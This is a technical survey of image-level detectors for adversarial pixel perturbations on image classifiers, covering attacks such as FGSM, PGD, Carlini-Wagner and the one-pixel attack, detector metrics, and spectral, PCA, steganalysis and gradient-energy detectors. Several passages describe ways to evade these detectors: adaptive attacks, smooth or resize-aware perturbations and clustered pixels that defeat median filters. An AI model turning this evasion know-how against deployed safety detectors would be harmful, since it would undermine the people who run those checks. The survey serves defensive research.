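# Detecting pixel-level adversarial attacks with efficient image-level detectors

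## Pixel changes, whole-image verdicts and how detectors are scored

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image's pixel values, within some limit, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. People usually cannot see the change, so a classifier may answer "doormat" for a photograph that still looks like a pepper. One defence is to retrain the classifier so that such changes no longer work. Another is to leave it as it is and add a detector, which tests each incoming image so that the system can refuse suspicious ones before anything acts on the classifier's answer. An image-level detector labels the whole image clean or adversarial and does not mark the changed pixels.

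"Pixel-level" here means that the attacker edits the pixels of the input. The phrase has another meaning in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel (road, pedestrian, sky) and an attacker tries to corrupt those labels. An image classifier gives the whole picture one label, so an attacker can change only that label.

### Images as numbers, attacks as limited changes

A greyscale image holds one brightness level per pixel, normally a whole number from 0 to 255, and a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue. An image $h$ pixels high and $w$ wide with $c$ colour channels is a list of $d = h \times w \times c$ numbers. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) write the classifier as a function $f$ that takes those $d$ numbers and returns one probability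 per class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

The attacker looks for a change $\zeta$ to the image $x$ that does as much damage as possible within a budget $\epsilon$. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, state this as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; \mathcal{L}(f(x+\zeta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change.

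In a greyscale image of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, a few-pixel attack might change only one pixel, from 100 to 255. Its size is 1 by the count of changed pixels (the $\ell_0$ measure), 155 by the largest change to any pixel ($\ell_\infty$), and also 155 by Euclidean length ($\ell_2$, the square root of the sum of squared changes). A dense perturbation might instead move every pixel up or down by 8 levels, which gives a count of 1,024, a largest change of 8, and a Euclidean length of 8 × √1,024 = 256. The one-pixel attack is as small as possible by $\ell_0$ but far over any usual $\ell_\infty$ limit, while the dense perturbation is small by $\ell_\infty$ but has the largest possible $\ell_0$ size. An experiment that caps the largest change at 8 levels therefore excludes one-pixel attacks like this one, and a good detection result from it does not carry over to them.

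Papers usually rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the dense budget above is written as 8/255. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, gives an example at twice that budget, 16/255. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, labels a clean test photograph "bell pepper" with confidence 0.41. A simple attack changes the label to "doormat", and a stronger one changes it to "maraca" with confidence close to 1.

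Five attacks come up again and again in experiments on detectors:

- FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) takes one step, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.
- PGD (projected gradient descent) repeats smaller steps of that kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a change that is as small as possible, most often in Euclidean length, and still produces the wrong class.
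- Square makes random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that hurt the classifier, using only the classifier's output scores.
- AutoAttack is a package of four attacks, Square among them, that needs no tuning by the tester.

FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner use the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, so the attacker needs the classifier or a good imitation of it. Square needs only the classifier's scores for the images it submits, though it may submit thousands. As most detector papers run them, all five attacks spread their changes widely over the image. Few-pixel attacks need other search methods. JSMA, for example, computes which pixels most influence the classifier's output and changes those first.

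### Before the classifier or beside it

Some detectors need only the image. Corbino adds up how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, divides by the sum of squared pixel values, and flags the image if the ratio is too high. The calculation doesn't use the classifier, so an operator can run it first and keep flagged images from reaching the classifier. The same test could in principle screen images for several different classifiers.

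Other detectors use what the classifier computes. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) place their detector beside the classifier. As the classifier processes an image, the system copies the activations of several inner layers (the numbers those layers compute) to the detector. If the detector flags the image, the system alerts an administrator and blocks the classifier's answer from taking effect, for instance from opening a door after face recognition. Such a detector can act before the answer is released, but only after the classifier has done its computation. The same is true of detectors that compare the classifier's answers to several altered copies of an image, which also require additional classifier runs.

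An operator needs a verdict on each image to know which ones to refuse. Zhou and colleagues instead test whether a batch of incoming images, taken as a whole, differs from a reference set of clean ones. An operator can use this test to detect that an attack is under way, but not to identify which image to refuse.

### Thresholds and the errors they trade

Nearly every detector computes a score for the image, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and flags the image when the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

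An early detector shows the arithmetic. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's answer to an image with its answer to a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and treats a large difference as suspicious. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a TPR of 95.3% and an FPR of 20.3% on CIFAR-10. Scaled to 1,000 images of each kind, the counts are:

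| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 adversarial images | 953 (true positives) | 47 (false negatives) |
| 1,000 clean images | 203 (false positives) | 797 (true negatives) |

*RAID* (2020), a paper on a randomised detector, defines TPR as TP/(TP + FN), here 953/1,000, and FPR as FP/(FP + TN), here 203/1,000. Overall accuracy is 87.5%, even though the detector turns away about a fifth of honest users.

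The 20% has a lot to do with the threshold, which the experimenters chose to maximise accuracy on a training set of clean and adversarial images. More recent work tends to fix the FPR first and accept whatever TPR follows. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, sets the threshold using clean images alone, for a target of 2%. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact rule. For a target FPR of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when the scores of $n$ clean images are sorted from lowest to highest. With 1,000 clean images and a target of 5%, that is the 951st score, with 49 above it. The rule keeps the expected FPR at or below the target provided that future clean images come from the same population as the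 calibration images. On 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, the paper's detector flagged 279, or 5.58%, which is within sampling error of the 5% target.

A TPR is informative only alongside the FPR, because a detector that flags every image has a TPR of 100%. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a TPR of 100% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, over the whole range of perturbation sizes. The FPR stays under 3% up to size 0.2, then climbs to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. On the much harder photographs of ImageNet, the TPR never falls below 98.8%, but the paper claims only that the FPR stays under 55% at size 1.0.

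### What a high AUC can hide

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) describes AUC as the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. According to the same paper, AUC is less suitable when one kind of image greatly outnumbers the other. Most running systems have this imbalance because attacks are rare.

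AUC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates (FPRs), including ones that no operator would tolerate. FPRs below 1% make up one hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A detector that caught no attacks until its FPR reached 1%, and every attack after that, would still have an AUC of 0.99.

Real detectors come close to this. Yang and colleagues compared their method with the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each class. They tested both as defenses for DenseNet, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

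| Attack and dataset | Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0% | 77% | 93% |
| FGSM, CIFAR-100 | ML-LOO | 0.974 | 31% | 81% | 94% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.966 | 48% | 91% | 94% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | ML-LOO | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |

The detector in the top row has an AUC of 0.951 but catches essentially nothing at 1% FPR. The Carlini-Wagner rows are perhaps a bigger problem for ranking detectors by AUC, since ML-LOO has the higher AUC but the lower TPR at both 1% and 5% FPR. The pattern persists in newer methods. Against FGSM at 8/255, the detector of Yun and colleagues catches 86.79% of adversarial images at 5% FPR but only 57.67% at 1%, although the AUC calculated from their published points is about 97%.

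Some recent papers therefore report the low end of the curve directly. *NeuroTrace* (2026) argues that security applications need few false alarms, and reports both the TPR at 1% FPR and the FPR at 95% TPR. However, these figures depend on very few images. With 1,000 clean test images, as in the comparison above, ten images determine the 1% threshold.

### What the attacker knows

All of these scores depend on who made the adversarial images. In a fixed attack, the attacker targets the classifier and ignores the detector. A detector-aware attack, which papers usually call adaptive, targets both together. Yun and colleagues build one by adding the detector's own score to the attacker's objective. The attacker then minimises

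$$-\mathcal{L}(f(x+\zeta),\,y) + \lambda \cdot s(x+\zeta),$$

where $s$ is the detector's score and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much effort goes into staying below the threshold.

Wang and colleagues regard the fixed attack as the typical situation. They argue that attackers can often obtain or imitate a well-known classifier but rarely see a detector's results, and would need something like a compromised server or a rogue employee to access the detector itself. The assumption that attackers rarely see the results seems a little optimistic, because in their own example the detector's verdict decides whether a door opens, and the person standing at the door can see whether it does.

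TPR and AUC don't measure the performance of the whole protected system, because the classifier still labels some adversarial images correctly when the detector misses them. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the classifier and detector as one function that returns either a label or a rejection. The system succeeds on an image only if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every allowed change, either rejects the changed version or labels it correctly. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which the system succeeds. Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, so a system can't score well by rejecting everything.

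That condition on clean images can lower a score considerably, and not every paper's "robust accuracy" includes it. Yun and colleagues start from a classifier that correctly labels 92.49% of clean CIFAR-10 images and none of the images that PGD has altered at 8/255. They count an attacked image as a success if the system either flags it or labels it correctly, and they report clean accuracy separately. At 5% FPR, the system succeeds on 99.27% of the PGD images and 88.70% of the clean ones. At 50% FPR, the first figure rises to 99.95% and clean accuracy drops to 48.70%. By Tramèr's measure, the system at 50% FPR could not score above 48.70%, however well it handled the attack. Any measured score is also an upper bound, because the definition covers every allowed change and an experiment tests only the ones its attacks find.

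### Why detection looked like the easier job

The main alternative to a detector is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples so that it resists them itself. This takes a lot of computation because the attack has to be run on the training images throughout training. With ten-step PGD, each image needs about ten extra forward and backward passes through the network each time it is used. Yun and colleagues add that adversarial training may make the classifier less accurate on clean images. Tramèr nonetheless describes it as the only empirical, rather than provable, defence that had stood the test of time by 2022.

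A detector avoids most of this burden. The classifier stays unchanged, the operator can adjust the threshold to suit the application, and fitting the detector may require only clean images. Corbino's test requires no training beyond choosing a threshold. Zhou and colleagues call detection the most lightweight defence.

Detection also looks easier than robust classification, but Tramèr proved that it is nearly as hard if we ignore the computation required. It looks easier because a detector only has to notice tampering, while a robust classifier has to recover the right label from the tampered image. The option to reject an image can never lower the best achievable score on Tramèr's measure, because a robust classifier can leave it unused and keep the same score, but how much the option adds is much less obvious.

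## Measurements of the traces that dense perturbations leave in pixel values

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show the same surface in the same light, so their values are similar. Lens blur and the camera's smoothing make them even more similar. Large jumps in brightness occur mainly at the outlines of objects, which take up a small part of most pictures.

FGSM and PGD have no mechanism for preserving the similarity between neighbouring pixels. FGSM often moves adjacent pixels in opposite directions. In a patch of clear sky, two neighbours that had the same value can end up 16 levels apart after an attack with a budget of 8. The detectors below measure such differences, and most of them need only the image. All the results come from fixed attacks.

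### Low-ranked principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and ranks them. If two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 50 levels across many photographs, and their correlation is 0.95, the direction in which both brighten together has a standard deviation of about 70. The direction in which one brightens while the other darkens has a standard deviation of only about 11. Adding 8 to both pixels is therefore a shift of 0.16 standard deviations along the first direction, while adding 8 to one and subtracting 8 from the other, a change of the same Euclidean length, is a shift of a full standard deviation along the second.

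A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such directions, and the low-ranked ones are mostly fine patterns in which neighbours disagree. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel built a detector on this in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*:

1. Centre the training images on zero, compute the covariance matrix $C$ of their pixel values, and decompose it as $C = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$.
2. For a new image $x$, compute $\Sigma^{-1/2}U^{\mathsf T}x$. This gives one coefficient per component, divided by the standard deviation that is normal for that component.
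3. Take the coefficients at the bottom of the ranking (from the 2,500th onwards for CIFAR-10) and compute their variance. A high variance is suspicious.

The detection AUC was 100% on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs) against FGSM with a step of 10 levels. Against an iterative attack that changes pixel values one level at a time, it was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The TPR at a low FPR can't be determined from these last two AUCs.

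The iterative attack also gave an AUC of 100% on MNIST, but I'd put little weight on that dataset.

On handwritten digits, FGSM images lay more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean average. The digits sit on a plain background, so some pixels near the border hardly ever vary, and presumably almost any change to them looks enormous.

### Fourier magnitudes

A Fourier transform rewrites each colour channel as a sum of waves, from slow ones that cross the image once to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. For a channel $X$ of $N \times N$ pixels, the coefficient for the wave numbered $(l,k)$ is

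$$\mathcal{F}(X)(l,k) = \sum_{m,n=0}^{N-1} e^{-2\pi i (lm+kn)/N}\, X(m,n).$$

Each coefficient has a magnitude, the strength of the wave, and a phase, which determines where the wave's peaks are. Sliding a pattern sideways (with wrap-around at the border) changes the phases but not the magnitudes. Perturbations in different places in each image can therefore produce the same magnitude pattern.

Lorenz's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, averages the changes that two of AutoAttack's component attacks make to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The pixel changes give no obvious clue of an attack, but the changes in the Fourier magnitudes are large and systematic. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes the same contrast.

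In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) turned it into a detector. They attacked VGG-16, an image classifier, and kept only the images that it labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. This left about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images for CIFAR-10, and they held back a fifth for testing. They trained a separate logistic regression for each attack, using all the magnitudes as inputs. Logistic regression forms a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a probability. FGSM, PGD and BIM (PGD without the random starting point) had a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner have no fixed budget. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest point where the predicted label changes and stops there.

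| Attack | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 62.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.1% | 54.8% |

The first three attacks use a fixed perturbation budget even when a smaller change would work, while the last two search for the smallest change that works. Phases were nearly useless for detecting any of the attacks. A detector trained on BIM images did at least as well on FGSM and PGD as on BIM, but the three attacks are closely related.

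The trace's position in the spectrum is less certain. Harder and colleagues split the waves into four bands by number. Bands 0 to 8 and 24 to 32 gave AUCs of only 53.8% and 59.0% against BIM, while the two bands between them gave 98% or more. They conclude that the trace is mid-frequency. But in the formula above, with $N = 32$, the fastest wave is number 16, and numbers 17 to 31 mirror 15 to 1. If the bands follow that numbering, both low-scoring bands contain slow waves, and the trace is in the fast half of the spectrum.

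Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, ran the same kind of detector on larger images. They argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong as a benchmark, because even a simple detector catches nearly all of it. Their main measure is the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and escape the detector, which takes no account of false alarms. The paper also gives F1 scores, which do depend on false alarms, and from these the FPR can be worked out if the test sets contain equal numbers of clean and attacked images. For AutoAttack and the version of the detector that reads only the image, the results are:

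| Images | Detector's classifier | Attacks missed | FPR implied by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Random forest | 0% | 8% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | Random forest | 11% | 34% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Random forest | 4% | 39% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | Logistic regression | 29% | 26% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Logistic regression | 21% | 22% |

With the random forest (a vote among many decision trees), much of the apparent gain from higher resolution comes from flagging more images, both clean and attacked. With logistic regression, false alarms and missed attacks both decrease, so AutoAttack seems to become somewhat easier to detect as images grow. Neither detector is close to usable on these ImageNet images. Detection of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner stayed near chance in most of the comparisons.

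### Features borrowed from steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in an image through tiny changes to pixel values, and steganalysis is the detection of such messages. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, applied its tools to adversarial examples, which disturb the same dependence between neighbours. The smaller of their two feature sets, SPAM, works as follows:

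1. Move across the image in one direction and subtract each pixel from the one before it.
2. Consider only differences from −3 to 3, which gives seven possible values.
3. For every run of three consecutive differences, estimate the probability of the third given the first two. There are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 such probabilities.
4. Repeat for all eight directions. Average the four horizontal and vertical sets, then the four diagonal ones, for 2 × 343 = 686 features.

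A flat run of pixels 50, 50, 50, 50 has differences 0, 0, 0. An attack that changes each pixel by one level might turn it into 51, 49, 51, 49, with differences 2, −2, 2. Clean photographs also contain some alternating runs because of sensor noise, so the evidence of an attack is how often they occur.

The larger set, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 different ways and counts combinations of four adjacent prediction errors. It has 34,671 features and takes much longer to compute. Liu and colleagues took 40,000 ImageNet photographs, attacked each one, and used 10,000 for testing. Their accuracies on clean and attacked images convert directly into FPRs and TPRs:

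| Attack | SPAM TPR | SPAM FPR | SRM TPR | SRM FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 levels | 94.3% | 5.1% | 97.9% | 2.4% |
| FGSM, 8 levels | 97.1% | 2.9% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% | 14.5% | 94.9% | 5.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 67.8% | 30.4% | 90.9% | 11.9% |

SRM detects substantial traces in DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, where the Fourier magnitudes revealed almost none. The datasets differ, so part of the gap may come from image size. Liu and colleagues say that their method does not perform very well on MNIST or CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. A 224 × 224 channel has 49,952 pairs of horizontally adjacent pixels for estimating the probabilities, compared with 992 in a 32 × 32 channel.

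When SRM gave more weight to the pixels an attack would most likely change, its FPR on Carlini-Wagner fell to 7.7% and its TPR rose to 93.4%. But estimating those pixels requires the classifier, so the detector no longer works from the image alone.

Each of these detectors was trained for the attack it was tested on. Liu and colleagues suggest running a series of them, one per well-known attack, but every extra detector adds false alarms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, tested detectors on attacks they weren't trained for, and many of SRM's accuracies fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. Even when SRM was trained for the right attack, its accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 99.7% for PGD to 65.6% for DDN, which searches for a very small Euclidean change. A neural network that Chen and colleagues designed for the task reached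 76.2% on DDN from the image alone, so SRM had missed some of the traces in the pixel values.

### The gradient-energy ratio

Corbino's detector from 2026 reduces the image to one number, $T$. For a single row of pixels and simple differences between neighbours, it is

$$T = \frac{\sum_i (x_{i+1}-x_i)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The numerator is the gradient energy. Dividing by the sum of squared pixel values means that multiplying every pixel by the same factor leaves $T$ unchanged. Here is a row of eight pixels with one edge in the middle, before and after a change of 4 levels per pixel:

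| Row | Gradient energy | Sum of squares | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.100 |
| 54, 46, 54, 46, 154, 146, 154, 146 | 12,048 | 100,128 | 0.120 |
| 46, 54, 46, 54, 146, 154, 146, 154 | 8,848 | 100,128 | 0.088 |

The second row adds +4 and −4 alternately, and the third starts with −4 instead. The perturbations are equally large and jagged, yet one raises $T$ and the other lowers it. The six flat pairs contribute 64 each in both cases. At the edge, the squared difference is $(100 \pm 8)^2 = 10{,}000 \pm 1{,}600 + 64$, and the 1,600 outweighs all the 64s combined. If the signs of the perturbation are unrelated to the edges, the ±1,600 terms roughly cancel over many pixels and leave only the 64s. The average $T$ of the two attacked rows is 0.104, slightly above the clean value.

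Corbino converts the image to greyscale and replaces the simple differences with more accurate gradient estimates that use more neighbours. The test image is a photograph of peppers that comes with MATLAB, resized to 227 × 227. FGSM raised $T$ to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times, depending on the order of the gradient estimate. A smooth wave with the same maximum change moved $T$ by less than 1%, so $T$ responds to how jagged a change is rather than how large.

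This demonstration uses one image at 16/255. The paper explains how to set a threshold from a collection of clean images but does not test this, so it reports no false-positive rate. If the added energy grows with the square of the perturbation, as it does once the edge terms cancel, a perturbation of 8/255 would add only a quarter as much. FGSM would then raise $T$ by a factor of about 1.8 and PGD by a factor of about 1.2 with the lowest-order estimate. Whether a factor of 1.2 is detectable depends on how much $T$ varies between clean photographs, which cannot be measured from just one.

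### FeatureLens

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (December 2025) combine several of these ideas and test them on far more images. Their detector computes 51 numbers from each image: 9 describe the Fourier spectrum, 39 the strength and direction of brightness gradients, 2 the edges and texture, and 1 the image's distance from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. For each attack, they used 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images and set aside 20% of the total for testing.

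XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best overall. When the training and test attacks matched, its accuracy was 99.75% on FGSM, 99.85% on PGD and 99.70% on Carlini-Wagner. It was 99.50% on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. The paper describes DAmageNet as a test-only dataset, yet its tables include detectors trained on it.

When XGBoost was trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet, its accuracy was 89.84% but its AUC was 99.25%. Adversarial images nearly always scored higher than clean ones, so most of the errors came from a poorly chosen threshold. Setting the threshold on clean images could probably avoid many of them.

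FeatureLens's Carlini-Wagner score is hard to reconcile with the other studies. FeatureLens reports 99.7% accuracy from 51 numbers, while Fourier magnitudes gave 55% on this attack and SRM's 34,671 features gave about 90%. Its accuracy was only 86.8% against a visual jailbreak attack at 16/255, which alters an image so that a model that takes both images and text complies with a harmful request. That is a much larger change than Carlini-Wagner normally makes, although the jailbreak set had only 1,000 images. The Carlini-Wagner images may have been unusually heavily altered. Alternatively, the clean and attacked files may have differed in some other way, such as how they were resized or saved, and the classifier may have detected that difference.

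### Must an attack leave a trace?

These studies show that particular attacks, run with particular settings, leave particular traces, but not that every attack must leave one. Yang and colleagues offer two theorems in support of a similar claim, but neither proves that every attack leaves a trace. The first is that the 51 features together move at least as far as two of them do, which is true of any list of numbers and holds even if those two don't move at all. The second is that if the features move far enough, a straight boundary can separate the attacked image from the clean one. Their proof uses the clean original to choose a new boundary for each pair of images, whereas a detector needs one boundary that works for all images without seeing the originals.

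In Harder and colleagues' experiment, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner fooled VGG-16 on every image but left almost nothing in the Fourier magnitudes for the detector to find. SRM's better results mean that these attacks may still leave some other kind of trace, but that has to be shown separately for each new feature set.

Smooth perturbations are a more basic problem for tests of jaggedness. Adding 4 to every pixel in the eight-pixel row is as large a change in $\ell_\infty$ as the alternating one, but it brightens the row without changing the differences between pixels, so $T$ falls to 0.094. Corbino's smooth wave was a control, and the paper does not report that it fooled the classifier. The result therefore shows that $T$ would miss a smooth attack, but not that such an attack works. Harder and colleagues cite earlier research that found convolutional networks sensitive to individual Fourier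 waves, and an attack built from those waves. An attacker who can choose the waves might be able to choose slow ones, though the attack might succeed less often or need a larger perturbation.

Clean images can also look attacked. Rearranging the eight clean values as 50, 150, 50, 150 and so on, like a striped shirt, gives a $T$ of 0.70, far higher than for either attacked row. An attack that brightens the dark stripes by 4 and darkens the bright ones by 4 lowers $T$ to 0.61. Gravel, grass and printed text all have a lot of fine detail, and a clean photograph of gravel could easily have a higher $T$ than an attacked photograph of the sky. Detectors with more features have more information to use, but they still have to tell natural texture from added noise.

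Resizing can remove both the attack and its trace. If a system halves the eight-pixel row by averaging neighbouring pairs, both attacked rows become 50, 50, 150, 150, exactly like the clean one. An attacker who expects the resizing would therefore change pixels in pairs, such as 54, 54, 46, 46. This pattern survives the averaging but leaves two jumps of 8 in the flat parts of the original row instead of six. Corbino attacks the photograph after resizing it, so the finest pattern is still intact. An attacker who can only upload a full-size file must attack before the resizing, so results from one case may not apply to the other.

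JPEG compression raises similar doubts. It divides an image into small blocks, rewrites each as a sum of waves, and rounds the coefficients, which removes much of the fine detail. Saving an attacked image as a JPEG probably weakens the trace, and it may weaken the attack too, which is why Liu and colleagues list compression among the existing defences. A threshold set on heavily compressed photographs could also flag clean images that have never been compressed. ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, and researchers normally add the perturbation after decoding them, so a detector trained on such pairs may partly learn to recognise pixels that have not been compressed since their last change. Compressing both the clean and the attacked images before the test would help to show whether the detector is responding to the missing compression or to the attack itself.

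Sometimes the trace comes from the attack software's settings. Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, examined attacks on ResNet50 and VGG19, two classifiers that first subtract an average colour from each image, so their inputs run from about −124 to 151. FGSM and PGD moved pixels towards 0 or 1, away from both ends of that range. Most clean images have some pixels close to the ends, so Lindqvist proposes flagging images that have none within 8 levels of either end. The $\ell_\infty$ version of Carlini-Wagner squeezed the pixels into the range 0 to 1, which left the images almost blank. One would expect this if the attack software had been set for inputs between 0 and 1. Lindqvist's rule would catch attacks made with that setting, but attacks set to the correct range should not leave the same trace.

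## Experiments on attacks that change only a few pixels

A one-pixel attack changes a single pixel by a large amount. The gradient-energy ratio and the Fourier detectors add up evidence over the whole image, which suits dense perturbations but dilutes the effect of a single changed pixel. In a flat grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, adding a checkerboard of +8 and −8 makes every pair of neighbours differ by 16 levels, and the squared differences over all 1,984 pairs total about 508,000. Raising one pixel by 155 instead creates only four differences, whose squares total 4 × 155² = 96,100. At 227 × 227 pixels, the checkerboard's total grows to about 26 million, while the single pixel's total is still 96,100. The Fourier transform doesn't concentrate the evidence either, because changing one pixel by 155 adds a number of magnitude 155 to every Fourier coefficient. A detector for few-pixel attacks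 probably has to work locally.

### How the one-pixel attack finds its pixel

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256³ colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel edits. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched these edits with differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses by combining them. Each guess is five numbers, giving the pixel's column, row, and red, green and blue values. The search needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients.

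1. Draw 400 guesses at random, with positions spread evenly over the image and colour values centred on 128.
2. For each guess, create a child from three randomly chosen guesses $a$, $b$ and $c$, using $a + 0.5\,(b - c)$. (The paper prints a plus sign inside the bracket, but the standard method subtracts.)
3. Apply each child's edit to the image and run the classifier to get the probability of the class the attacker wants.
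4. Keep the child if it does better than its parent, and otherwise keep the parent. Repeat for up to 100 generations.

If $a$ = (10, 20, 200, 40, 90), $b$ = (14, 18, 250, 30, 60) and $c$ = (8, 22, 190, 50, 100), the child is (13, 18, 230, 30, 70). The steps are large at first because the guesses differ widely, and the steps shrink as the guesses converge. A child competes only with its own parent, so the search can keep several promising pixels at once.

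Su and colleagues attacked three networks on two versions of CIFAR-10. The percentages are the share of images for which some one-pixel change produced a wrong label:

| Network | Kaggle version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The often-quoted figures of around 70% come from the Kaggle version, which includes rotated, blurred and clipped images and some with random bad pixels. That experiment also included images that the network had misclassified before the attack. On the original version, the experimenters attacked only correctly classified images, so the right-hand column is the better measure. Changing three or five pixels raised success on the Kaggle images to 86–87%.

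On ImageNet, AlexNet classified only 57% of clean images correctly, and the attack fooled it on 16.04% of 150 images. The wrong class it predicted had an average probability of just 22.91%. All of these networks are old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

The search ran the classifier an average of 12,400 to 20,000 times per image on CIFAR-10 and 25,600 times on ImageNet, enough that a deployed system might detect the queries.

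### Fewer pixels, larger changes

An attack that changes only a few pixels generally has to change each one by a large amount. Suppose that changing any pixel by one level moved a classifier's score by the same small amount, and that changing the label took 1,000 levels in total. A dense attack could change 1,000 pixels by one level each, but a five-pixel attack would have to change each one by 200. Real classifiers are not this simple, and some pixels matter far more than others, but measured attacks follow the same pattern. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the average one-pixel edit changed each colour channel by 123 to 145 levels on CIFAR-10 and by 158 on ImageNet.

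Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, ran the $\ell_0$ version of Carlini-Wagner, which keeps reducing the number of changed pixels, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. As that number fell, the share of changed pixels with extreme values rose, reaching about 90% at the end. When they tried to steer the attack towards milder values, the share stayed below 80% in only 5% of cases.

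The 90% figure would be more informative with a baseline, because with cut-offs such as 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, many ordinary pixels also count as extreme. The increase in the percentage during the attack is better evidence of the trade-off than its final value.

### A median filter on smooth and textured patches

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Here is a 3 × 3 patch from a smooth grey surface, with an attacked pixel at its centre:

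$$\begin{pmatrix} 98 & 101 & 99\\ 102 & 255 & 100\\ 97 & 103 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sorted values are 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 255. The fifth of the nine is 100, so the filter changes the centre from 255 to 100. An averaging filter would have changed it to about 117, leaving some of the spike. The drop of 155 is also a strong signal for a detector.

But the same nine values could come from a clean photograph of a star, a distant headlight or a glint on metal. The filter would remove that bright point too, and a detector that flags large drops would raise a false alarm. To tell the two cases apart, a detector would need evidence beyond these nine values, such as the rest of the image or the classifier's response to the bright point.

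Clustering the changed pixels can also defeat the filter. If an attacker arranges five white pixels in a plus shape, five of the nine values in the window centered on the middle pixel are 255, so the median is also 255. The filter removes the four arms but leaves the middle pixel.

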